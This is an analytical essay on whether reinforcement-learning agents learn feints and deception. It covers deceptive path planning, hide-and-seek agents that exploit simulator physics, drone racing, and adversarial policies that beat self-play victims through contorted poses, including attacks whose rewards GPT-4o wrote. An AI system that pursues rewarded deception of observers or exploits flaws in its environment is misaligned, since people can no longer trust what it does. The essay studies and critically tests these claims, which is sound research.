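In other systems the designers provide no feint and only create a situation in which hiding something pays. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, which appeared a few months before the sumo study, use a task of this kind called "physical deception". A team of agents knows which of several landmarks is the target. An adversary wants to reach the target too, but has to infer which one it is from the team's movements. *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the reward, which depends on how close the nearest team member is to the target and on how far away the adversary is. In its simplest form this is

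r = (adversary's distance from target) − (nearest team member's distance from target)

Suppose two agents protect one of two landmarks that lie 2 units apart. If both go to the target, the adversary can follow them, and the reward falls to 0. If each agent takes one landmark, the adversary can only guess, so it ends up 0 or 2 units from the target and the team's reward averages 1. Covering the other landmark doesn't lower the team's reward because only the agent nearest the target counts. A lone agent has to approach the target, which reveals it to the adversary.

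The designers intended this concealment, as the task's name shows. But it isn't a feint, because no agent pretends to start one action and then does another. The adversary may be just as uncertain at the end of the match as it was at the start.

Researchers usually report success rates for this task but don't all define success the same way. *MAVIPER* (2022) counts the team as successful if it covers all the landmarks at once, and the adversary if it reaches the true target during the match, so both sides can succeed in the same match. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) counts either side as successful if it gets within a small distance of the target.

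Under both definitions, an adversary that guesses blindly between two landmarks succeeds half the time, so perfect concealment should produce a success rate of about 50 per cent if the adversary has no time to visit both. A much lower rate could mean that the team actively misleads the adversary, or only that the adversary is bad at reaching landmarks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by revealing the target to the same adversary and measuring how often it gets there.

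The learning algorithm, MADDPG, is one of the four that Liu and Peng later used. During training, a separate network called a critic evaluates each agent's actions using what every player observed and did. During a match, the critic is not used, and each policy receives only its own agent's observations. Training can therefore use full knowledge of the adversary's behaviour to shape a policy that does not predict what the adversary will do.

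Lowe and colleagues also train several sub-policies for each agent and pick one at random for each match, to guard against overfitting to one rival. A trick that works on only one version of the adversary would earn less reward under this scheme.

### Paying an agent to leave a false trail

Deception is part of the reward itself in the work of Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*. Their agent has to reach a goal while misleading an observer about where it is going. The observer is a formula that assumes people and machines take roughly efficient routes. Its belief that the agent is heading for goal G is proportional to

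P(G) exp(V_G(now) − V_G(start))

where P(G) is the initial probability of G, and V_G is higher when the remaining route to G is cheaper. The agent earns a bonus for exaggeration, equal to the observer's belief in the most likely decoy minus its belief in the true goal.

Suppose two goals are equally likely at the start, and V_G rises by 1 for each unit the remaining route shortens. If the agent steps one unit closer to the decoy and no closer to its true goal, the observer gives the decoy a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent, and the true goal 27 per cent, so the bonus is 0.46. An alternative bonus rewards ambiguity and is highest where the agent is equally far from the true goal and the decoys.

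The agent can collect a bonus only on its first visit to each location, which stops it from circling beside a decoy. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal. If it runs out of time, it loses 1 point and its deception bonuses. After training on six small gridworlds (maps made of squares), the agent could navigate deceptively through a simulated forest it had never seen, even though it perceived only its immediate surroundings. Fatemi and colleagues could adjust how much it exaggerated its movement towards the decoy by allowing it 15, 20, 25 or 30 extra steps.

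This agent receives reward directly for making a formula produce the wrong belief. The observer never intercepts it and never learns that it takes misleading routes. In the 2017 contests, by contrast, once the exploration reward had faded, a false start brought reward only if it helped to win the match. A feint that persisted through training under those conditions would be better evidence that misleading an opponent is useful, but someone would first have to show that it was a feint.

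### Three marks of a feint

Researchers can measure each part of the definition of a feint without knowing what the agent represents internally. The parts are resemblance to a real action, a changed reaction from the opponent, and a follow-up that benefits from the change.

Researchers could measure how closely the 2017 kicker's sway before a shot to the left resembles its sway before a shot to the right by training a program to predict the side of the shot from the kicker's movements up to the moment when the goalkeeper has to commit. The program should receive only what the goalkeeper observes. If the two sways look the same, the program will do no better than always guessing the more common side. If it predicts nearly every shot, the sway reveals which side the kicker will choose.

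Replaying one saved position with and without the sway would also measure the goalkeeper's reaction, since a feint should change how often the goalkeeper moves to each side.

The benefit of misleading the goalkeeper is harder to measure, because the sway could also steady the kicker. Researchers could record the goalkeeper's motor commands in a match without the sway and replay them in a match with it. The players don't normally touch before the shot, so the goalkeeper would move the same way both times. If the sway still raised the scoring rate, it would be helping in some other way, such as by improving the kicker's balance. If the gain disappeared, it must have come from the goalkeeper's reaction. This method wouldn't work in sumo, because every shove changes how the body moves in response to the recorded commands.

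| System | Resemblance | Changed reaction | Profit from the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wampler and colleagues' sword fighters | Built in: feint and attack share an opening | Not counted | Part of the calculation, not counted |
| Liu and Peng's boxers | Built in: feints are pieces of attacks | Shown in chosen examples | Only total reward |
| Fatemi and colleagues' path planner | Route heads towards a decoy | Calculated from a formula | None: the reward pays for the false belief |
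| Bansal and colleagues' kicker (2017) | Not measured | Described, not counted | Not measured |
| Yin and colleagues' boxers (2026) | Not measured | Not measured | Landing rate for all punches together |

The physical deception task doesn't fit the table because its agents conceal a target without faking an action. Among the agents that learned by self-play, the 2017 kicker comes closest to having one of the marks on record, because its goalkeeper learned to respond to its motion. But a goalkeeper also responds to the kicker's motion when there is no feint, and the kicker would still have to score more often because of that response.

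## Transfer to new tasks, new opponents and real robots

Researchers can also test what a movement is for by changing the conditions that produced it. For example, they could remove the 2017 kicker's goalkeeper. If the kicker still swayed at first, that would prove little, because a trained network keeps producing learned movements whether or not they are still useful. But if the kicker kept training with an empty goal and the sway had only served to mislead goalkeepers, it should slowly disappear.

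Bansal and colleagues didn't try this with the kicker. In their only transfer test, they took a humanoid trained on sumo, removed its opponent and gave it no further training.

### A sumo agent in the wind

The humanoid had to stay standing while a simulated wind pushed it. Bansal and colleagues replaced all the numbers describing its opponent with zeros. Taken literally, a relative position of zero puts the opponent in the same place as the humanoid, which can never happen in a match. After 50 calm steps, a gust of strength F hit the humanoid. The force fell by 10 per cent at every step, halving in about seven steps. A new gust of the same initial strength followed every 50 steps. The wind blew towards the edge of the ring in half the episodes and towards the centre in the other half. An episode ended when the humanoid fell or left the ring, or after 500 steps.

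The comparison agent was a humanoid trained alone to walk, tested with the wind blowing either in or against its direction of travel. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over 200 episodes, of the number of steps before each agent failed.

| Force F | Sumo agent | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 |
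| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 |

The sumo agent lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weakest wind, but only 1.3 times as long in the strongest. Its results varied widely between episodes, but the difference is too large to be sampling error. With 200 episodes per agent, the 28-step gap at force 600 has a standard error of about 4. The real gap at force 200 is probably larger than the table shows, because the 500-step limit must have cut short some of the sumo agent's best episodes.

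OpenAI's post about the study says that agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately". That is roughly right for the strongest wind, in which the average walker fell before the second gust, but in the weakest wind the average walker stayed up until after the third gust.

The comparison is also unequal. A walker spends much of its time on one leg and was never trained to stay in place, whereas the sumo agent was first rewarded for standing near the centre and then spent most of its training being shoved. Bansal and colleagues give no results for calm air, so some of the walker's falls may have had other causes. A better comparison would use the sumo agents whose exploration reward never faded, which learned to stand but not to fight. If they fell sooner than the fighters, competition must have improved the fighters' balance.

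The sumo agent could keep its balance without seeing an opponent, even against a kind of push it had never experienced. This makes it less likely that its fighting stance was only a response to one rival's habits. It is unclear whether the crouch or the width of the feet kept the agent balanced.

The test can't tell us anything about deception. A feint earns its reward through an opponent's mistaken reaction, and wind doesn't react.

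### Opponents that improve between rounds

In the RoboSumo arena built by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, simulated ants, bugs and spiders play several rounds against the same opponent, and either side may update its policy between rounds. Because the ants and spiders were weaker, the researchers made them heavier so that no body had a clear advantage at the start.

They compared four ways of dealing with a changing rival. One agent didn't adapt at all. Another had a memory that it kept from match to match and also received its previous reward as an input. A third, which they call tracking, simply continued its PPO training. The fourth used meta-learning, in which training prepares the policy to be updated quickly. An update has the form

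φ = θ − α∇L

where θ stands for the starting parameters, L is the negative of the reward collected in recent matches, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α is the step size. Meta-learning chooses θ and α so that three such steps, based on matches against the present opponent, produce a policy φ that does well against the opponent's next version.

In the main test, the agents faced three rivals they hadn't met in training, one with each type of body. In each round, an agent faced a later version of its rival that had played 90 more matches against itself, but the agent had only three matches per round to learn from. In most pairings, agents trained by meta-learning raised their win rates within about 100 matches, while the win rates of the others often fell.

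With more than 50 matches per round, tracking caught up with the meta-learner and could compete with these rivals too. The meta-learner gained almost nothing from the extra matches because it always took three update steps from the same starting point. Al-Shedivat and colleagues then played 105 agents against each other in 1,000 such series, and the meta-learners had higher skill ratings than other agents with the same type of body and network.

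The win rates may have fallen partly because the rivals learned to counter the agent's fixed tactics, but the rivals were also getting better at sumo in general. A rival that had only learned to push harder would also lower the agent's win rate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the agent against equally strong rivals, only some of which had learned to counter its particular habits.

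An agent facing an opponent that learns could in principle act honestly early on to make a later feint work better. This couldn't happen in the main test, because the researchers had saved every version of each rival beforehand, so nothing the agent did could affect what the rival learned. The meta-learners' training also used saved opponents and looked only one round ahead. Their success shows that an agent can learn to adapt quickly, but it doesn't show that an agent can manipulate another agent's learning.

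During the test, agents still received step-by-step rewards for staying near the centre, approaching the opponent and pushing it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues think their method probably wouldn't work if agents were told only who had won.

### Forts, ramps and box surfing

So far the agent's task has changed little. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents could use what they had learned from hide-and-seek in quite different tasks.

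The game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Hiders earn 1 point per step if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each match, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. The agents are simple round bodies that can move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place, but they get no direct reward for using these objects.

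At first, the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million matches, the hiders began to build forts out of boxes and walls. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the forts. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million matches in total, seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so an agent that holds on to the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort.

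Other tricks depended on the simulator's physics. According to Packt Hub's summary, hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts but not the surfing.

The same training, with the same reward, produced both the fort, which looks like a sensible plan, and surfing, which looks like a bug. So a sidestep or sway that resembles a human athlete's move isn't evidence that the agent arrived at it the way a human would. People notice the resemblance because they already know the human tactic.

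Baker and colleagues also measured the tactics more carefully than the 2017 study did. In three independent training runs, they recorded how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These figures clearly show fort building and the defence against surfing. Surfing itself appears only as a slight rise in box movement, so it would have been easy to miss without the recordings.

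The sequence also depended on variety in training. With random rooms and walls, agents went through all six stages even when each team had one member. Without walls, one-member teams reached only two stages, and hiders sometimes carried boxes as shields instead of building forts.

To test transfer, the researchers replaced the trained network's last layer with random numbers and trained the agent on five new tasks. They compared it with an agent trained from scratch and with one that had first learned to explore by earning rewards for reaching situations it had rarely been in.

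| Task | What the agent must do | Effect of training in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both others |
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes have gone left and right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the explorer |
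| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The last result is surprising because the hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of matches. Agents from the earliest stage, before they used any objects, did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. OpenAI's post on the study says that the agent clearly has the skill of moving objects precisely but can't use it in other contexts after only a little training.

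This suggests that the hiders had learned to build forts in hide-and-seek, but not a general idea of shelter that they could apply to a cylinder. Replacing the last layer may have made the test too hard, though, since that layer turns the network's activity into movements. An easier test would leave the network intact and change one thing at a time, such as the object to be hidden.

The same doubt applies to the sumo lure. A sidestepping agent might do well at the edge of a round ring without having learned anything general about making opponents overshoot. Moving the match to a square ring, or to a platform with a gap in the middle, would be a simple test.

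### Football on real robots

A tactic that depends on a flaw in the simulator should fail on real hardware. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained agents to play one-against-one football in MuJoCo, the engine used for the 2017 contests. They then ran the agents without further training on two-legged robots 51 cm tall.

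The agents first learned to get up from the ground and to score against an opponent that fell over and stayed there. They then played earlier copies of themselves. Agents trained without that first stage, and rewarded only for goals scored and conceded, never learned to stand. Instead, they rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg.

To get the movements to work on real robots, the researchers varied the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the delay in its observations during training, and also gave it random pushes. Agents trained without these variations and pushes fell over every step or two on the real pitch and couldn't score.

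In simulation, agents learned to walk faster by leaning forward, but real robots that did this often lost their balance and fell on their faces. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. Competition and simulated physics had favoured the lean, whereas the designers intended the upright posture that replaced it.

The basic skills transferred fairly well from simulation to the real robot. Starting from the ground, the agent scored within ten seconds in 35 of 50 attempts (70 per cent) in simulation and 29 of 50 (58 per cent) on the robot. A difference this small could be due to chance.

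Haarnoja and colleagues also tested some of the tactics with controls, which the 2017 study lacked. In one simulated situation, a motionless opponent had the ball. In all ten trials, the agent walked to the line between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the agent walked straight to the ball, so its route depended on where the opponent was.

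In ten trials on the real pitch, an opponent stood between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around the opponent in all ten and scored in nine. In 14 trials with the opponent off to one side, the robot walked straight to the ball and scored in 13. This is good evidence that the response to an obstacle transfers to real hardware, but the designers had partly encouraged that response by including a penalty for interfering with the opponent in the rewards.

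The agent also changed its footwork, taking about 30 short steps to approach an opponent with the ball and about 20 longer ones when the opponent was elsewhere. Human defenders shorten their steps to react quickly, but Haarnoja and colleagues don't claim that this explains the agent's steps. It may have been moving more slowly to stay on the line between the ball and the goal.

The evidence for other tactics, such as blocking shots and shielding the ball with the body, comes from descriptions of matches on the real robots, without comparable counts. The controlled tests did not include a feint. The opponents in them never moved, so the tests could show that the agent responds to an opponent's position but not that it can provoke a reaction.

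Like the boxing agents, the football agents could only be fooled by movements they could observe. Each agent received its opponent's position and velocity on the pitch but nothing about the opponent's arms and legs, so a quick run to one side might mislead the agent, but a dummy kick on the spot wouldn't.

The agents coped with unfamiliar opponents. Haarnoja and colleagues tested them against a fixed set of six opponents, with five training runs for each method. Agents trained by self-play did slightly better against these six than agents that had trained directly against them. At least part of what the agents learned through self-play therefore worked against opponents other than copies of themselves, although the result is based on matches won, not on the use of any particular tactic.

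### Drone races

Contact sports are hard on robots, and the boxing bouts on real humanoids were reported without win rates. Drone racing has produced more quantitative results. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones in simulation and raced them indoors, where cameras supplied each 32-gram drone with its rival's position and velocity.

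Most earlier racing agents earned points for closing the distance to the next gate, so a drone that moved sideways to obstruct a pursuer lost points. Pasumarti and colleagues instead gave drones 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the rival, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for the whole lap earns 110 points before penalties, and one that follows earns 30. A drone can earn the points for leading either by flying faster or by getting in its rival's way.

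They report that overtaking and blocking emerged under these rewards. They also found that the drones' flying transferred to real hardware more reliably than that of drones rewarded for progress towards the gates, and that it generalised somewhat to new opponents. However, the transfer result is about flight, and the evidence for strategy is qualitative.

Blocking is hard to distinguish from ordinary racing, because a leader on the fastest line is often in its pursuer's way. To tell them apart, researchers could start many races with the leader in the same position and the pursuer on the left, on the right or absent. A leader that is blocking should move across with the pursuer, while one that is only following its best line should fly the same path each time.

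Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced up to four drones at once, at up to 22 metres per second. Some races included Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who flew a drone with the same hardware. The learned policy had trained against its own past versions and a fixed pool of other racers.

In five one-on-one races against Schaepper, the policy always finished, while he completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. He had completed all ten of his solo trials. According to Geles and colleagues, he was usually behind in the races and took increasing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control.

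By the definitions used here, Schaepper's crashes while chasing the drone were an accidental effect of its speed, though a spectator could see a lure because the leading drone's flying drew its rival into a mistake. The policy had never met a human in training, so it can't have been rewarded for making human pursuers crash. It was also faster on an empty track, with a best time of 16.1 seconds against Schaepper's 17.1. The results against him also provide little evidence about tactics such as blocking, which a faster drone hardly needs.

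Geles and colleagues say that their agents learned to block rivals and to yield when overtaking was unsafe, without being programmed to. But the reward includes a proximity coefficient that lets the designers adjust the balance between aggressive and safe flying, so collision avoidance was not left entirely to competition.

In simulated drone races run by Geles and colleagues, four agents that had learned together, without past versions or other opponents, hardly ever collided because each had settled on a different line around the track. This looked like yielding, but it depended on racing the same partners as in training. When each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average. Policies trained against past opponents completed about 90 per cent in the same test with four drones. The best of them, which had also trained against the fixed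 pool of other racers, still fell to 56 per cent when eight drones shared the track, twice as many as it had ever met in training.

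## Tests with blinded players and opponents trained to exploit them

The racing drones failed when they met more rivals than they had trained against. Gleave and colleagues set out to provoke failures in the 2017 games. They took the policies OpenAI had released, kept them fixed, and trained a new opponent to beat each one. They call the new opponent an adversarial policy and the fixed agent its victim.

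In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. It never touches the runner, but the runner falls over, and the blocker wins 86 per cent of the games. The normal blocker, which trained alongside that runner, wins 47 per cent.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence from these games that one body's movements can mislead another, although nobody watching the blocker would call its behavior a feint.

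### Training against an opponent that can't learn

The attackers had no access to the victims' network weights and could learn only by playing against them. They trained with PPO, as the victims had, but without an exploration reward. At the end of each match, an attacker received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

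In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave says he had not expected this to work. A beginner moving at random faced a skilled opponent and could learn only from the final result. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying anyway.

Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim, kept the best, and played 1,000 games for each pairing. With that many games, the gap between 86 and 47 per cent for this pair of agents is very unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI had released only one runner for You Shall Not Pass, so the result comes from the best of five attackers against a single victim. The other games had three or four victims each.

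### Blinding the runner

The blocker may have been winning only because its body on the ground was an obstacle the runner couldn't get past. To test this, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a constant value typical of the blocker's position at the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the runner.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
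|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% or less |

Masking makes the runner win less often against the normal blocker, as expected, but it wins nearly every time against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker uses the same policy whether or not the runner is masked, and a real obstacle would also stop a runner that couldn't observe it. The runner's defeats must therefore come from how its network responds to the numbers describing the blocker's body.

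The table also shows that wins are not transitive, so a single ranking of these policies by strength would make no sense. The normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner almost always beats the adversarial blocker, and the adversarial blocker beats the normal runner far more often than the normal blocker does.

The runner's network has no memory, so the blocker can't build up a false expectation in the runner over several seconds. Each of the blocker's poses directly affects only the torques the runner chooses at that instant, though a bad choice can leave the runner off balance when it makes later ones.

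The reason a strange pose leads to such bad choices is less certain. Gleave's best guess, which he gave to Filan, is that self-play teaches an agent to use any feature of its opponent that helps it win, even one that is easy to manipulate. Suppose a kicker has learned to shift its step by half the angle at which the goalkeeper leans, and this helps it against ordinary goalkeepers. If those goalkeepers lean by up to 10 degrees, the shift never exceeds 5 units. A goalkeeper lying twisted on the ground might have a lean of 90 degrees, and the resulting shift of 45 units would make the kicker fall. The numbers are invented, and real networks combine many such features.

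Researchers could also use masking to test the 2017 tactics. They could freeze the goalkeeper's view of the kicker during a sway while leaving its view of the ball unchanged. As a control, they could freeze its view of the kicker for equally long in approaches without a sway. If the sway no longer raised the scoring rate, it must have worked through what the goalkeeper observed.

### A shoot-out against nobody

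Gleave and colleagues also tested whether strange positions alone could beat these agents, using opponents that moved at random and opponents whose motors exerted no force. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, these opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time, so the runner can cope with a body that merely collapses in front of it. It had probably encountered many such collapses early in training, when blockers were still learning to stand.

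In Kick and Defend, however, the random and lifeless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of the shoot-outs, because the kickers often missed.

The adversarial goalkeeper's win rate should be compared with that rate, not with zero. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that this goalkeeper also never stands up or touches its victim. It did better against the median victim than the best normal goalkeeper did, but some of its wins must come from kicks that would have missed anyway.

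The result also weakens the case that the kicker's sway is a skilled deception. An agent that misses an undefended goal this often probably has trouble placing its feet and aiming, which are the two most ordinary explanations for quick sideways steps. If it scores on fewer than half of its shots against a trained goalkeeper, the discount factor alone can reward it for delaying the kick.

### Kneeling in the ring

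In humanoid Sumo, an attacker loses as soon as it falls over, so the adversarial policy kneels in the centre of the ring and doesn't try to knock its opponent down. The first victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. The kneeling attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less often than the best normal opponents did.

The results against the other two victims weaken the case that the fighter uses a lure, making itself look like an easy target so that its opponent overreaches. The first victim's matches could be described that way on their own, but much of the success must depend on how that victim happens to attack.

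Kneeling may also help for purely mechanical reasons, because a low, broad body is hard to tip over. Masking had its clearest effect in You Shall Not Pass, but Gleave and colleagues say it had a similar effect in the other games, which suggests that the kneeling body also disturbs its victim through what the victim observes. In Sumo, confusion and stability are harder to separate because the fighters have to make contact.

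(In human sumo, a wrestler whose knee touches the ground has lost. The simulated rules evidently allow it, so the attackers could use a posture that the real sport forbids.)

### Ants and the number of joints

Adversarial ants won against their victims much less often than the humanoid sumo attackers did. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an opponent observes 15 numbers describing an ant's body and 24 describing a humanoid's. An attacker that controls more of these numbers has more ways to produce a combination that the victim has never observed.

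But an ant is also much harder to knock over. Gleave told Filan that an ant stays up if its motors just exert a constant torque, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. A confused ant may therefore make equally bad choices and still stay up. Filan suggested pitting an adversarial ant against a humanoid, which would keep the attacker's 15 numbers and give it a victim that falls more easily. Gleave liked the idea, but his team had used only OpenAI's own agents, so that nobody could blame the result on poor training, and OpenAI had never trained that pairing.

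*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that the number of joints matters so much. In its simulation, a robot has to load two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human moves about across a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human can't touch the robot, and the human's position, just two coordinates, is irrelevant to the task. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that took random steps, then trained simulated humans to make the robots fail. Some of these humans learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and then the robot froze for the rest of the episode. In the worst case, a robot's average reward fell from close to the maximum of 6 to below zero.

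These attacks sometimes worked on robots that the attacker had never met. The attacks stopped working when Lim and Soh trained the robots with a human that walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, which took it over more of the map. Judging by their network weights, the robots still took the human's position into account, but they had apparently seen enough different positions to respond sensibly to all of them. In this simple world, the weakness came largely from a lack of variety in training, and the two coordinates of the human's position were enough to exploit it.

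### What the networks' activity adds

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the victims' networks, 128 numbers at each time step. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 multi-dimensional bell curves, to the activity recorded against a normal opponent, then calculated how probable the activity against other opponents was under this model. Adversarial opponents produced the least probable activity.

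This fits the idea that the victims are confused, but confusion can't be the whole explanation. According to the paper, random opponents produced activity in the victims that was only slightly more probable than the activity trained opponents produced, yet they hardly ever win in You Shall Not Pass. (In the interview, Gleave recalls a much larger difference in probability.) A victim can evidently be in a very unusual state and still run past its opponent, so training must have found particular poses that disrupt the victim, not just rare ones.

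In Sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activity in a fighter's network as improbable as that produced by random opponents. An alarm triggered by unusual network activity would therefore also go off against ordinary wrestlers.

### Retraining the victim

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker alone reduced its loss rate against that blocker from 86 or 87 per cent (the paper gives both figures) to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A second runner, retrained against both opponents chosen at random for each game, resisted the attack about as well and kept more of that skill. It still lost 57 per cent of its games to the normal blocker, compared with 48 per cent before the retraining.

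Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. New adversarial blockers beat them at least as often as the first one had beaten the original runner. These blockers also lie on the ground, but they win by tripping the runner.

Tripping is not deception by the definitions used here, because it acts physically on the runner's legs. On video, both generations of blocker sprawl on the floor while the runner falls over, so a casual description would be the same for both. The masking test can distinguish them in principle, since masking a runner should not help it against a blocker that trips it.

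Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. Retraining seems to have stopped the attacks that rely on confusion, at least for this runner and this method, and forced the next attacker to do something physical. They suggest continually adding new opponents to a training pool and training each for a long time against one fixed victim.

### Two changes to the rules

The attackers played under slightly different rules from the 2017 agents, and both changes favour the attackers' style. One was that Gleave and colleagues counted every stopped runner as a win for the blocker, even if the blocker had fallen.

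Under the original rewards, the adversarial blocker would score 0 for each win, because it finishes on the ground, and −1000 for each defeat. It loses 14 per cent of its games, so it would average −140. The normal blocker loses 53 per cent of its games, so it would average −530 plus 470 times the share of its wins that it finishes standing. It would score better than the adversarial blocker only if it was standing after more than about 83 per cent of its wins. Lying down could therefore still be a reasonable way to play under the original rewards, but they gave blockers a strong incentive to find a way of winning that left them upright.

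The change in Sumo matters more because it lets an attacker win without touching the victim. Gleave and colleagues dropped the rule that a fall without contact is a tie. Under that rule, an opponent gained nothing by causing such a fall, so self-play gave it no incentive to learn how. Gleave and colleagues do not report how many of the first victim's falls happened before it touched the kneeling attacker, so it's unclear how well kneeling would have worked under the old rule.

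Neither change exaggerates the victims' weakness. A runner that failed to cross and a fighter that fell untouched also lost 1000 points under the original rules, so both had a strong incentive to stay on their feet. The changes do affect how likely an opponent in ordinary self-play would have been to learn these attacks.

### What follows for intent

The blocker in You Shall Not Pass is a case of functional deception. It was rewarded only for winning, and the masking test confirms that it won because the runner reacted wrongly to its pose. None of the tactics that Bansal and colleagues listed has evidence this good.

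The contorted fall deceives the runner, but it isn't a feint, because it doesn't resemble the start of a block and no second movement follows to exploit the runner's mistake. The researchers hoped to find a weakness, but they didn't specifically reward the blocker for lying down. The results also don't show that the blocker predicts the runner's reaction. It may adopt roughly the same pose whatever the runner does. Replaying the recorded motor commands from one fall in many new games would help show whether the blocker needs to watch the runner.

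This is a reason to be cautious about human-like interpretations of the 2017 videos. A kicker's sway might happen to put its body into a pose that the goalkeeper's network handles badly, causing the goalkeeper to stagger and concede. Spectators would see a classic feint, even though the goalkeeper was never led to expect a shot to one side. A goalkeeper fooled by a feint should move towards the side that the sway suggests, whereas one that has only been thrown off balance should move in ways that have little to do with that side. Researchers could count these movements in recordings.

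A good counterargument is that an adversarial policy trains against an opponent that never changes. It faces that one victim for 20 million steps, equal to about 49 training cycles of the 2017 system. Gleave admits some sympathy for the victims. He tells Filan that anyone who kept playing chess against him while wiping his memory after each game would probably find some incredibly stupid mistake that he makes reliably. Agents in self-play meet many versions of a rival that keeps learning, so a sidestep or sway that lasts through hundreds of cycles is less likely to depend on a single glitch.

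The interview contains evidence for and against this view. When the researchers trained normal opponents further against the frozen victims, the opponents did not improve. Small changes to ordinary play did not produce the strange attacks, and only agents that started from random movements found them. Self-play therefore seems unlikely to find them late in training. But Gleave also expects many individual self-play updates to just exploit some silly bug in the current opponent, and two agents that have only played each other can share a blind spot that nothing in their training pushes them to fix. The chargers in the 2017 sidestep run may have had such a blind spot.

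### Later attacks on the same games

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) built stronger attackers for these contests in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. They trained a second network to imitate the victim while the attacker was learning, and used its forecasts of the victim's behaviour to guide the attacker's training. They report significantly higher rates of wins and draws than earlier methods achieved. They also report that victims retrained against their attackers became more resistant to attackers produced by other methods, a benefit Gleave and colleagues did not find from their own retraining.

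Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the attackers' rewards. It proposed four reward formulas per round, looked at how well attackers trained with each, and revised the best one. The researchers then looked for critical moments, in which a single bad action by the victim does unusual harm. At those moments they paid the attacker an extra reward of the form

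(change in the victim's action) − (change in the victim's observation)

An attacker gets the most reward from this by moving in a way that looks almost normal to the victim but makes it do something quite different. Here the designers rewarded misleading movements directly, whereas in the earlier experiments such movements were rewarded only if they helped the attacker win.

| Game | 2019 method, repeated | Written reward | Written reward and critical moments |
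|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |

The first column is surprising because the 2019 method succeeded only 51 per cent of the time when Jiang and colleagues repeated it in You Shall Not Pass, compared with the 86 per cent that Gleave and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may be because Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five attackers, and the repeat may have been less well tuned. Either way, the 86 per cent figure is better read as what the method can achieve than as its usual success rate.

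The newer attackers may also win without misleading their opponents. The written reward for Sumo favors a stable upright posture, control of the ring and upsetting the opponent's balance, all of which are part of good wrestling. The main results include no tests with masked victims, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from confusion.

The test of critical moments is more useful for thinking about feints. When Jiang and colleagues forced the victim in Kick and Defend to act randomly at some ordinary moments, its failure rate rose from 48 to 51 per cent. Random actions at the same number of critical moments raised it to 83 per cent. A deceptive movement that disturbed the opponent only briefly could therefore decide many of these contests if it came at a critical moment. A further study could check whether the kicker's sway tends to coincide with the goalkeeper's critical moments.

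### Defences and their limits

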